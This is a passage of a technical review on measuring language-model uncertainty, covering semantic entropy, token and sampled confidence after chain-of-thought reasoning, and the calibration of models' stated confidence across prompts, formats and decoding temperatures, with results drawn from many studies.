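Similarity is a bad guide when one detail decides whether an answer is right. In one finance question, the correct answer was December 15, 2022, and the model gave the same day in 2021. On handwritten checks, a single misread digit changes the amount but barely changes the vector. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 on the checks, while a score that used the degrees of similarity directly, without forming groups, reached 0.77 on the same samples. On summaries of financial texts, semantic entropy had 0.49 and the ungrouped score 0.75. The grouping had therefore discarded useful differences between the samples. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, the ungrouped score reached only 0.58 on the checks and 0.47 on the summaries, so removing the groups does not solve the problem in general.

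Averaging similarity over pairs of answers avoids a hard cutoff, but the result is hard to interpret. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested this method with five answers per TriviaQA question from a small Llama model at T = 0.7. The average score was 38%, although 51% of the answers were right. An average similarity of 0.38 doesn't mean that 38% of the samples agree, so the score needs calibration even if the model's own probabilities are accurate. The score's AUROC of 0.79 was respectable but below the 0.84 for the probability of the whole answer. The comparison isn't exact because that probability was computed for a separate set of answers, 61% of which were right.

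Grouping is easiest when the possible answers are fixed. *Mind the Gap* had ten open models answer multiple-choice clinical questions at length and grouped the responses by the chosen option. It drew ten responses per question and shuffled the options each time, so that a preference for one position wouldn't look like agreement. Semantic entropy gave the best overall combination of ranking and calibration among the methods tested. Good ranking didn't always come with good calibration, though. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUROC of the models compared in detail but was among the worst calibrated. These results provide little evidence about open answers, where someone must first decide which responses are equivalent.

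### Errors that every sample repeats

Even with perfect grouping, unlimited samples would show only how likely the model is to give each answer. If a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia 95% of the time, more samples will make the estimate of that 95% more precise.

In a programming contest example from Dai and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote a correct program with probability 0.07, while a single wrong behavior had probability 0.23. As the number of samples grows, that behavior becomes increasingly certain to win a vote. Across three models and two sets of problems, the largest group of programs was wrong in 52% of cases, including problems the models couldn't solve at all. When at least one sample was correct, a wrong group was still larger than every correct group in 12% of cases.

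The wrong programs also clustered. The entropy of the errors was 0.65 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale where 1 means errors spread evenly over all the observed wrong behaviors. Semantic entropy works best when errors scatter, and these models' errors scattered only partly.

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it answers correctly under another prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first found questions that a model consistently answered correctly under a direct prompt, then reworded the prompt without changing the question. Some of the resulting errors came with high certainty, at rates of 9% to 43% across the settings they tested. Repeated sampling under the changed prompt would make such an answer look reliable. The problem appeared in base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, so post-training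 can't be its only source.

Changing the task can expose some of these errors. Dai and colleagues ask the model to solve a related problem that needs a different algorithm, such as recovering a program's input from its output. They then run both programs and check whether the results are consistent. The second program is unlikely to contain a mistake that exactly matches one in the original. When the results were consistent, the original program was 16% more likely to be correct than one that passed the checks used for comparison. The method used about five times as many tokens as a simple vote, and it works only when a computer can test the relationship between the answers, which isn't possible for most factual questions.

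### Models whose samples barely vary

Post-training can make samples agree even when the model has no good reason to be certain, an effect often called response homogenization. In the earlier reward example, training raised an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.92. The chance that five samples at T = 1 all give that answer then rises from 8% to 65%, a larger increase than T = 0.5 with top-p 0.9 causes. Restoring the original odds by temperature alone would require a temperature of about 5.9, which would probably turn any answer longer than a few tokens into nonsense.

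Pawar and colleagues measured how often this kind of agreement causes semantic entropy to miss hallucinations. They drew ten responses per question at T = 1 on the text datasets and looked only at questions where the model had hallucinated. All ten responses fell into one group for between 39% (AmbigQA) and 99% (financial summaries) of these questions. Semantic entropy is then zero, the same score as for a fact the model consistently gets right. With GPT-5.4, its AUROC on the seven datasets was between 0.48 and 0.62, often no better than chance.

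The study doesn't show how much of this agreement comes from post-training, because it included no base models. Some of it comes from the grouping, as the results for GPT-5.4's summaries show, and some must come from errors that the models learned in pretraining. Comparing a base model with a post-trained one, using the same prompts, sampling settings and grouping method, would separate these causes. Users of these models can't take unanimous samples as good evidence that an answer is right.

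Before relying on semantic entropy, a user can check for this problem with a few hundred questions whose answers are known, by computing the share of wrong answers for which all the samples form one group. If the share is high, the user can read some of those samples to see why. Differences in names, dates or amounts suggest a grouping mistake, which a stricter threshold or a better entailment judge may fix. If the samples do repeat the same claim, the user needs a different measure of uncertainty.

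Token confidence can supply part of that signal, because a model may write the same date in ten samples while giving other digits some probability each time. Pawar and colleagues combined the average entropy of the most likely candidates at each token with the variation in token confidence across samples. Among questions whose samples formed a single group, the median score was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of those hallucinations scored below the median for correct answers. The model gave these wrong answers consistently and assigned high probability to their tokens, so neither kind of score could flag them.

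## Reading confidence when the model reasons first

Most of the answers scored so far came straight after the question. Many current models write a chain of thought first, so the probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on that chain as well as on the question. Once the chain contains "so the total is 18", the model assigns nearly all of the next-token probability to 18, whether or not the arithmetic was right. Token confidence therefore mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the chain, and gives very little information about whether the chain is correct.

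### The probability of an answer as a sum over chains

A model can reach the same answer through many different chains. The probability that it gives answer a to question x is therefore a sum over every chain r it might write:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Suppose that 55% of chains, weighted by their probability, conclude that the answer is A, and the other 45% conclude that it is B. After each chain, the model gives 0.99 to that chain's conclusion and 0.01 to the other answer. Then

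p(A | x) = 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.549

Runs that reach A and runs that reach B both have a token confidence of 99%, but repeated runs would give A only about 55% of the time. A user who asks twice could therefore get two different answers, each with 99% token confidence.

The 0.99 is a correct value of p(A | x, r), the probability of answer A given prompt x and one reasoning chain r. The model's uncertainty is in which chain it samples, p(r | x), and the probabilities of the answer's tokens don't include that. Averaging those probabilities over many runs doesn't recover this uncertainty, because nearly every run contributes another 0.99. Including the probabilities of the chain's tokens doesn't help either, because any exact chain of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability.

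The share of samples that give an answer estimates that answer's total probability across all reasoning chains, provided that each sample uses a new chain. If a user kept one chain that reached A and resampled only the answer, A would come up 99% of the time. Even with new chains, the share can be lower than the model's accuracy, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for base models that reasoned before answering, or higher, as after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

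### A test on questions about images

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets: pet breeds, general knowledge about pictures (OK-VQA), mathematics problems with figures (MathVista) and expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro). For each of the 16 pairs of model and dataset, the model answered once directly and once after a prompt to think step by step.

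The researchers compared three kinds of confidence. Token confidence was the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, excluding the chain of thought. Sampled confidence was the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. Self-reported confidence was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The averages below come from the ECEs they list for each setting.

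| Confidence | Average ECE, direct answer | Average ECE after reasoning | Settings where reasoning improved ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.25 | 0.32 | 3 of 16 |
| Sampled | 0.34 | 0.24 | 16 of 16 |
| Self-reported | 0.34 | 0.33 | 10 of 16 |

Token confidence was the best calibrated of the three measures in 13 settings when the models answered directly, but sampled confidence was the best in 13 when they reasoned first. The best average ECE barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24, which is still poor, so reasoning mainly changed which measure was best calibrated. Gemma 3 4B got only about 20% of the exam questions right, yet its samples agreed so often that the ECE was 0.54. Welch and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 with truncation, so the decoder may have caused some of this agreement.

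Reasoning also made token confidence worse at ranking answers. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reasoned before answering MathVista questions, its accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, but the PRR of its token confidence fell from 0.43 to 0.22. The PRR of its sampled confidence rose from 0.35 to 0.68. A version trained to reason got 80% right, with a PRR of 0.01 for token confidence, which is no better than chance, and 0.77 for sampled confidence.

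Pet breeds were an exception to the good results for sampling. On that task, reasoning lowered the same model's accuracy from 79% to 76% and halved the PRR of sampled confidence, from 0.53 to 0.26. Token confidence in the direct answers had a PRR of 0.71, better than any confidence measure available after reasoning. Where reasoning doesn't improve the answers, skipping it and using the direct answer's probabilities is better.

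To test the explanation, the researchers took reasoning chains that mentioned the model's final answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the answer's probability. On OK-VQA, this raised the PRR of token confidence from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On MathVista, masking the answer raised the PRR only from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 for direct answers. The test is less informative for mathematics because a calculation can imply its result without stating it, and masking numbers also damages the calculation.

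Length alone doesn't explain the added confidence, because confidence was lower on average for longer reasoning chains. Welch and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer as each MathVista chain progressed. This probability rose at almost the same rate for wrong answers as for right ones.

The problem also occurs with text. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods based on agreement between samples held up better under step-by-step prompts than methods based on a model's internal state or its evaluation of its own answer.

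Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, measured how the distortion grows with the length of the reasoning chain. They had Qwen3.5-27B write one chain for each of 8,359 decisions with fixed options, then cut each chain off at several lengths and read the probabilities of the option letters. For each length, they used a separate set of decisions to fit the temperature that best matched these probabilities to the right answers. The fitted temperature rose from 1.61 with no reasoning to 4.07 with the full chain of up to 4,096 tokens. In a decision between two options, a raw reading of 0.99 would become 0.95 at a temperature of 1.61 and 0.76 at 4.07.

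Accuracy rose over the same range from 62% to 83%, so the added confidence was partly justified, but the raw probabilities rose faster. Fitting a separate temperature for each reasoning length kept the ECE between 0.017 and 0.036. So token confidence can still be usable after reasoning if the options are fixed and the evaluator has labeled examples at the same reasoning length. The correction doesn't carry over to other models, since Qwen3.8-27B needed a temperature of 5.31 for its full chains.

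### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

A model that states its confidence after reasoning can base that confidence on the reasoning. If the reasoning produced two plausible answers and did not clearly favor either, the model could report 60% confidence even though the token for its chosen answer has a probability of 0.99. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favorable results. It compares six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models built on the same base, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. All the models followed the same instructions to reason about the question, then about their confidence, and then choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all three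 metrics (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons.

On TriviaQA, a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the instruction-tuned version. The two models were about equally accurate. The instruction-tuned model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels, while the reasoning model used more of the scale.

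The results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode match to three decimals in every column of the main tables. These are different models, so one set is probably a copying error, and the results need checking. This matters because Qwen3 offers the cleanest comparison, between two modes of one model. The overall finding doesn't depend on either set, since leaving out either model's six comparisons still gives 27 wins out of 30.

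Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the chains at many points and asked for an answer and a confidence. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rose when the chain added a supporting fact, fell when the chain turned to Pericles, and rose again when the chain ruled him out. Across questions, the reasoning models became better calibrated as their chains progressed, while the ordinary models showed no such trend. Removing the steps that explored alternatives or went back over earlier work made calibration worse. Adding examples of such steps to the prompt also improved the ordinary models' calibration, so at least part of the benefit comes from how the chain proceeds.

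Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They varied the reasoning budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The model read statements from United Nations climate reports and guessed whether the scientists had assigned them low, medium, high or very high confidence. Its overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a second task, about how sure experts were that various substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

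*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that a model settles on a hypothesis early and then writes reasoning that supports it, so a longer reasoning budget makes it more confident without making it right. The paper tests Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four prompts asking for increasing amounts of reasoning.

The paper's data don't support its title's claim that reasoning budgets induce overconfidence. The gap between average stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.49 with no reasoning to 0.25 with the most. Adding each gap to the accuracy shows that average confidence stayed between 0.95 and 0.99, so the gap changed mainly because accuracy did. The paper's ECEs can't be right, because an ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap, and the paper gives an ECE of 0.015 and a gap of 0.245 for the heaviest reasoning. Only 42% of the responses were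 usable. The early-commitment idea may still be correct, but this experiment is no evidence for it.

### What explains the disagreement

Much of the conflict between Yoon and Lacombe comes from their different metrics. Lacombe and colleagues measured whether the model rated scientific claims more highly than experts did, but didn't ask how sure it was of its own rating. A model could answer "very high" where the scientists wrote "high", be only 40% sure of that choice, and still count as overconfident. Their result shows that reasoning can bias a judgment about evidence, but it doesn't contradict a finding about a model's confidence in its own answers.

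The best evidence on reasoning budget comes from *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compares low, medium and high reasoning effort in OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the ECE by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy barely rose and the ECE increased.

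These two results may reflect the same behavior. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If the GPQA changes are in percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points while accuracy rose by 11. On SimpleQA, a similar rise in confidence would come without a matching gain in accuracy.

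The vision-language results fit this account. In 13 of the 16 settings, reasoning moved accuracy and the ECE of self-reported confidence in opposite directions. On OK-VQA, it made all four models less accurate and worse calibrated. The effect on accuracy is therefore a useful guide to the effect on ECE, partly because the ECE of any score that stays near the top of the scale will fall as accuracy rises.

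Accuracy can't explain everything, because Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on TriviaQA with little or no gain in accuracy. But they started with ordinary models that wrote short chains and compared them with reasoning models that considered alternatives, whereas Mei and colleagues started with models that were already reasoning and gave them more effort. Some reconsideration may stop a model from always reporting 95%, while further reasoning may only add support for an answer it has already chosen. No study here compares both steps in one model, so this is a guess.

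The effect of reasoning effort also differs between models. On questions that stayed wrong at every level of effort, moving from low to high raised the ECE by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so o3-mini expressed noticeably more confidence in its wrong answers. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), changing the reasoning level of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed its grading accuracy by at most 1.2 points and its ECE by at most 0.009.

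Longer reasoning chains can lower confidence on tasks where missing answers are easy to notice. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on tasks with several valid solutions. As the tasks became harder and the models found fewer of the solutions, their confidence stayed high with short chains but fell with long ones.

The reasoning budget alone is therefore a poor predictor of overconfidence. An evaluator should compare confidence and accuracy at each reasoning level the model will use, and separate the questions that reasoning doesn't help answer. Counting expressions of doubt in the reasoning chain can't replace this comparison. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning chains from 15 models and found that training models to reason makes them express uncertainty more often, but these expressions often don't predict errors.

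### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence before it starts to reason, when the number has to mean something different. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define the two quantities as follows, where z is the chain and y the answer:

confidence before reasoning = P(correct | x)

confidence after reasoning = P(correct | x, z, y)

Confidence reported before reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, averaged over all the chains it might write, while confidence reported afterward estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves each question in a large group 55% of the time. Before reasoning, 55% is a calibrated report for every question. Afterward, if the model can partly distinguish its good chains from its bad ones, it might report 75% for half of the answers and 35% for the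 other half. Both sets of reports can be calibrated, but the earlier one, like the constant score in the first section, can't separate right answers from wrong ones within the group.

A model's average confidence over all the questions should be the same before and after reasoning, because both averages should equal its accuracy. If the average is 55% before reasoning and 80% after, at least one of the two is miscalibrated. An evaluator can detect this without knowing any correct answers, but needs them to find out which one is wrong.

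Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to write an earlier and a later confidence number, using a calibration reward for each. The model answered each training question several times. The target for the earlier number was the share of those answers that were right, and the target for the later number was 1 if the answer it accompanied was right and 0 if it was wrong. On mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's later confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.028, against 0.059 for the best method with a single confidence number. The researchers used the same problems to pick the best training checkpoint for every method, so these errors are probably somewhat too low.

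Swapping the two targets made little difference to the smaller model on mathematics. But on three other datasets, both models were worse calibrated with the swapped targets. For example, the larger model's ECE on GPQA was 0.143 instead of 0.025. This supports matching each number to the information available when the model writes it.

Confidence moved in the right direction during reasoning, but only slightly. On the datasets outside mathematics, the smaller model's confidence rose by about 5 points on average when its answer was right and fell by about 4 when it was wrong. The model had therefore formed most of its uncertainty estimate before it began to reason.

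A model's confidence in its direct answer doesn't account for how much reasoning could help. On date comparisons in the *ThinkJev* experiments, Qwen3.5-27B got 35.5% right when answering directly and 99.0% right after reasoning. Calibrated confidence in its direct answers would average 35.5%, far below its accuracy with reasoning. On chess puzzles, reasoning raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 45.8%. Low confidence in the direct answer correctly indicated a likely error on both tasks, but reasoning fixed most of the errors only on the date comparisons.

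In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a model's confidence in its direct answer to decide when it should reason. This preserved accuracy while avoiding 25% to 30% of the reasoning in realistic conditions. The best confidence signal differed between models, and for Qwen3-8B none of the four they tried consistently beat choosing at random which questions to reason through.

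### Which signal to read

| Situation | Signal |
|---|---|
| The model answers directly and briefly | Token confidence from the raw probabilities at T = 1 |
| The model reasons first, and several runs are affordable | The share of complete runs that give the displayed answer |
| The model reasons first, and only one run is affordable | Stated confidence after the answer, tested on known questions at the same reasoning level |
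| The options are fixed, and labeled examples and token probabilities are available | Token confidence after reasoning, with a temperature fitted for that model and chain length |
| The user must decide whether to give the model the question at all | Stated confidence before reasoning, tested against the share of runs that solve such questions |
| The user must decide whether a direct answer needs reasoning | Confidence in the direct answer, together with evidence that reasoning helps on that kind of question |

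Repeated runs use many tokens when the reasoning chains are long. The reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL model wrote about 1,400 tokens of reasoning per MathVista question, so ten samples took about 14,000 tokens to score an answer of one or two tokens. Running the samples in parallel saves time but not tokens.

Each run also needs to start in a new conversation. Welch and colleagues asked a model to reason through and answer 200 MathVista questions again with its earlier work still in the conversation. After a single earlier answer, the probability of the next answer rose to nearly 1. Getting the same answer after asking "are you sure?" in the same chat therefore adds almost no evidence that the answer is right.

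## Asking the model to state its confidence

A user can ask any hosted model to state its confidence, even after a long chain of thought, because this takes only one run and no access to log-probabilities. The user still has to choose how to ask, and the same decoding process produces the stated number and the rest of the text.

### Ways to ask

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence rating in one reply. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares this baseline with more elaborate prompts. In one, the model breaks the problem into steps and rates its confidence in each, and the user multiplies the ratings. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, so long solutions get low overall confidence even when the model rates every step highly.

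Asking in a separate turn lets the user keep the answer fixed and change only the confidence question. In a typical setup, *The First Token Knows* (2026) gives the model the question and its answer, asks for a single integer from 0 to 100, and limits the reply to six tokens. Xiong and colleagues ask for the confidence score in a new chat, because people often find errors more easily in someone else's answer than in their own. Fixing the answer also allows a fair comparison with token confidence, because both scores and the verdict must refer to the same answer, as Kim and Kang point out.

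The user can ask for words such as "likely" instead of a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten ordered phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. An evaluator has to convert the words to numbers before computing an ECE. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) describe a conversion that assigned each of five labels the accuracy of the answers given that label. This circular method makes any set of labels look calibrated, so they used a fixed conversion instead.

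The user can also prompt the model for several guesses with a probability for each. Listing alternatives is meant to draw some probability away from the first guess. Xiong and colleagues call this the top-K prompt and credit it to Tian and colleagues (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the user can ask for a probability for every option and rescale the numbers to sum to 1.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which measures confidence from token probabilities instead of a written number. The user shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If "True" has probability 0.72 and "False" has 0.18, P(True) is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80. This method requires log-probabilities, but its result doesn't vary with the sampling settings as a written number does.

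### Results from 2023 to 2026

Tian and colleagues tested models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the science questions in SciQ. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error. RLHF had probably distorted those probabilities, so stated confidence could be better calibrated than they were and still be poorly calibrated.

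Xiong and colleagues tested five models, from Vicuna 13B to GPT-4, on eight datasets covering common sense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning, law and ethics. The models were highly overconfident. Better prompts could reduce the ECE substantially, though they helped larger models less, and it remained difficult to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence. In one comparison, a method that used only the model's text had an AUROC of 0.522, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A method that used the model's internal probabilities reached 0.605, a gap Xiong and colleagues call narrow.

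Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Averaging the published results over the eleven models shows how much this gap varied by test:

| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
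|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false questions) | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval (guessing a person's age at death) | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the others, so the overall gap of 9 points depends heavily on the mix of questions. The average for the logic puzzles also combines two very different groups of models. Four models averaged 96% correct with a stated confidence of 94%, while the other seven averaged 37% correct with a stated confidence of 78%.

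HaluEval was the only test that asked for the model's confidence in a separate turn. The prompt presented each answer as one the model had given earlier, although about half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average confidence of 96%.

In LifeEval, the model guesses how long a person of a given age and sex will live and states its confidence that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. For the 1-year range, stated confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, stated confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The real probability rose by 82 points between the two ranges, while stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and any score that responds too weakly to difficulty will show it.

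Part of the underconfidence on SciQ and SAT-EN may come from the format, because those prompts required a probability for every option while BoolQ required only one number. The format can't explain all of it, since LifeEval also required one number and answers to its easiest questions were still underconfident.

On LifeEval, the five reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the six ordinary chat models. Some of the reasoning models had probably memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose ECE was still only 0.04, so memorization doesn't fully explain the results.

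### The confidence number is decoded too

Michael and colleagues ran ten of the eleven models at a temperature of 0 and the other, o3, at 1.0, the only setting it accepts. The ten models' confidence figures therefore came from greedy decoding, and a different temperature could have given different figures for the same answers.

Suppose a model has written its answer and is about to write its confidence. It gives a probability of 0.55 to "95", 0.25 to "80" and 0.20 to "60", and each number is a single token. The decoding rule then determines what the user sees:

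| Decoding | "95" | "80" | "60" | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 89 |
| T = 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 84 |
| T = 2 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 81 |

The answer and its chance of being right are the same in every row. Lowering the temperature moves the average stated confidence toward the number the model is most likely to give. Here that number is high, so the model sounds more confident. If it were 60, a lower temperature would make the model sound less confident.

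A single report at T = 1 is also very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, work out the cost of this noise. For a report q with average q̄ and any target t,

average of (q − t)² = (q̄ − t)² + variance of q

Suppose 84% of answers like this one are right, so reporting 84 every time would be ideal. A single draw at T = 1 averages 84, but its variance adds 0.019 to the Brier score. Greedy decoding always reports 95, which is 11 points too high, but this bias adds only 0.012, so greedy decoding scores better than a single draw in this example.

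### Using the whole distribution of numbers

A user with log-probabilities can compute the average directly. If every number is one token, this means multiplying each number by its probability and adding up the results. Many models write numbers digit by digit, so Fan and colleagues use a formula for confidences written as decimals such as 0.8:

confidence = p("1") + p("0") × (average first decimal digit) / 10

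Here p("1") and p("0") are the probabilities that the number starts with 1 or 0, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose they are 0.05 and 0.95, and that after "0." the model gives 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5. The average digit is 8.3, so the confidence is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.83, or about 0.84.

The calculation needs log-probabilities at the right positions but no extra generation. It ignores the second decimal, so an answer of 0.95 counts as 0.90. Including the second digit is harder because its probabilities depend on the first digit, and a single run gives them only for the first digit that was chosen.

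Fan and colleagues compared this average with the written number for Qwen3-8B, before any training of their own, using responses generated at T = 0.7. On mathematics, the average raised AUROC from 0.644 to 0.765 but lowered ECE only from 0.472 to 0.442. On programming, AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.782 and ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.389. The average was more useful for telling better answers from worse ones, but it left nearly all the overconfidence in place. Even the small drop in ECE may come from ignoring the second decimal, which lowers the scores and so reduces the error of an overconfident model.

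Without log-probabilities, the user can keep the answer fixed, ask for the confidence several times at T = 1, and average the replies. In the example above, averaging ten replies would reduce the standard deviation from 14 points to about 4. Each reply is only a few tokens long, but the model has to process the question and answer each time unless the provider stores them. Ten replies take far more computation if the model reasons before giving each number.

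The average should be a plain one. Xiong and colleagues use a different formula to combine several samples, each with its own answer and confidence:

combined confidence = (sum of confidences for the chosen answer) / (sum of all confidences)

A confidence-weighted vote divides the total confidence stated for an answer by the total stated across all samples. If three samples all answer "the Danube" at 60% confidence, the result is 180/180, or 100%, because the stated confidence level cancels out when the samples agree. This method may help to choose between answers, but it discards the doubt that the model expressed.

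There is very little evidence on how much temperature changes stated confidence. Fan and colleagues tested only one temperature, and Michael and colleagues used one setting per model. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, argues that temperature sweeps would add little. Its reason, for answer labels, is that one token already has nearly all the probability. If the probability is equally concentrated on one number when a model states its confidence, temperature will barely change that number, and averaging will recover very little.

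A user can measure how temperature affects stated confidence by taking a few hundred fixed answers and asking the model for its confidence in each one 20 times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). The results show whether the average changes and how much individual reports vary. The user doesn't need to know which answers are correct. If log-probabilities are available and each confidence number is a single token, the user can calculate the results at every temperature from one set of raw log-probabilities per answer.

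### Numbers near the top of the scale

Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. They suggest that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. The reward for confident wording described earlier could also raise the numbers.

Newer models still tend to state high confidence even when they are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The stated confidences clustered near the top of the scale even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of them were below 0.5. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the small vision-language model Qwen2-VL stated 0.90 almost every time.

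Reasoning models seem to state their confidence in finer steps. On LifeEval, 61% of their confidence reports were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the chat models, though the share ranged from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Repeated values limit what a user can do with the scores. If a model gives 60% of its answers a score of 95, no threshold can withhold only the worst fifth of those answers, because they all have the same score. Computing the average from the token probabilities can break some of these ties, which probably explains part of the AUROC gain Fan and colleagues found.

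### Changing the format changes the ranking

If stated confidence measured something stable in the model, different ways of asking should rank the answers similarly. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each of six factual and mathematical question sets. They asked for confidence in three formats: an integer from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA", and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

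They had decided in advance that the rankings should have a correlation of at least 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The results were far lower:

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Integer and label | 0.126 |
| Integer and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The models' stated confidence contradicts their choices most clearly in the answer-or-pass format. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p), so answering is worthwhile when p is above two thirds. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 points. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where their stated confidence was 90 or higher.

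Ghosh and colleagues describe the templates as "slightly different", which understates the change from naming a number to making a decision under a penalty. The correlations are also low partly because the integer scores bunch near the top of the scale. Of the 15,000 integer reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and a nearly constant score can't correlate strongly with anything. Larger models may be more consistent, but this experiment is a good reason to check before treating two formats as interchangeable.

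In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested ten confidence methods, including stated confidence, on eleven models and found that most scores changed little when the prompt changed while the answer kept its meaning. But they measured how far the scores moved, not whether their ranking stayed the same. By that measure, a model that switches at random between 90 and 95 looks very stable, even though the order of its scores is meaningless.

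Xia and colleagues also found that most methods gave nearly the same score when the answer's meaning changed. Ordinary tests can miss this. In a simulation, they built a score that reflected only the difficulty of each question. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A user can check for this by supplying two conflicting answers to one question in separate chats and asking how confident the model is in each. If the model gives both 90%, at least one number is far too high.

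### Whether a model can report its own temperature

The decoder applies the temperature after the network has computed its logits, so unless the prompt includes the temperature, the model's only evidence of it is the text already sampled. With access to the sampling settings, a model could in principle correct its stated confidence for them.

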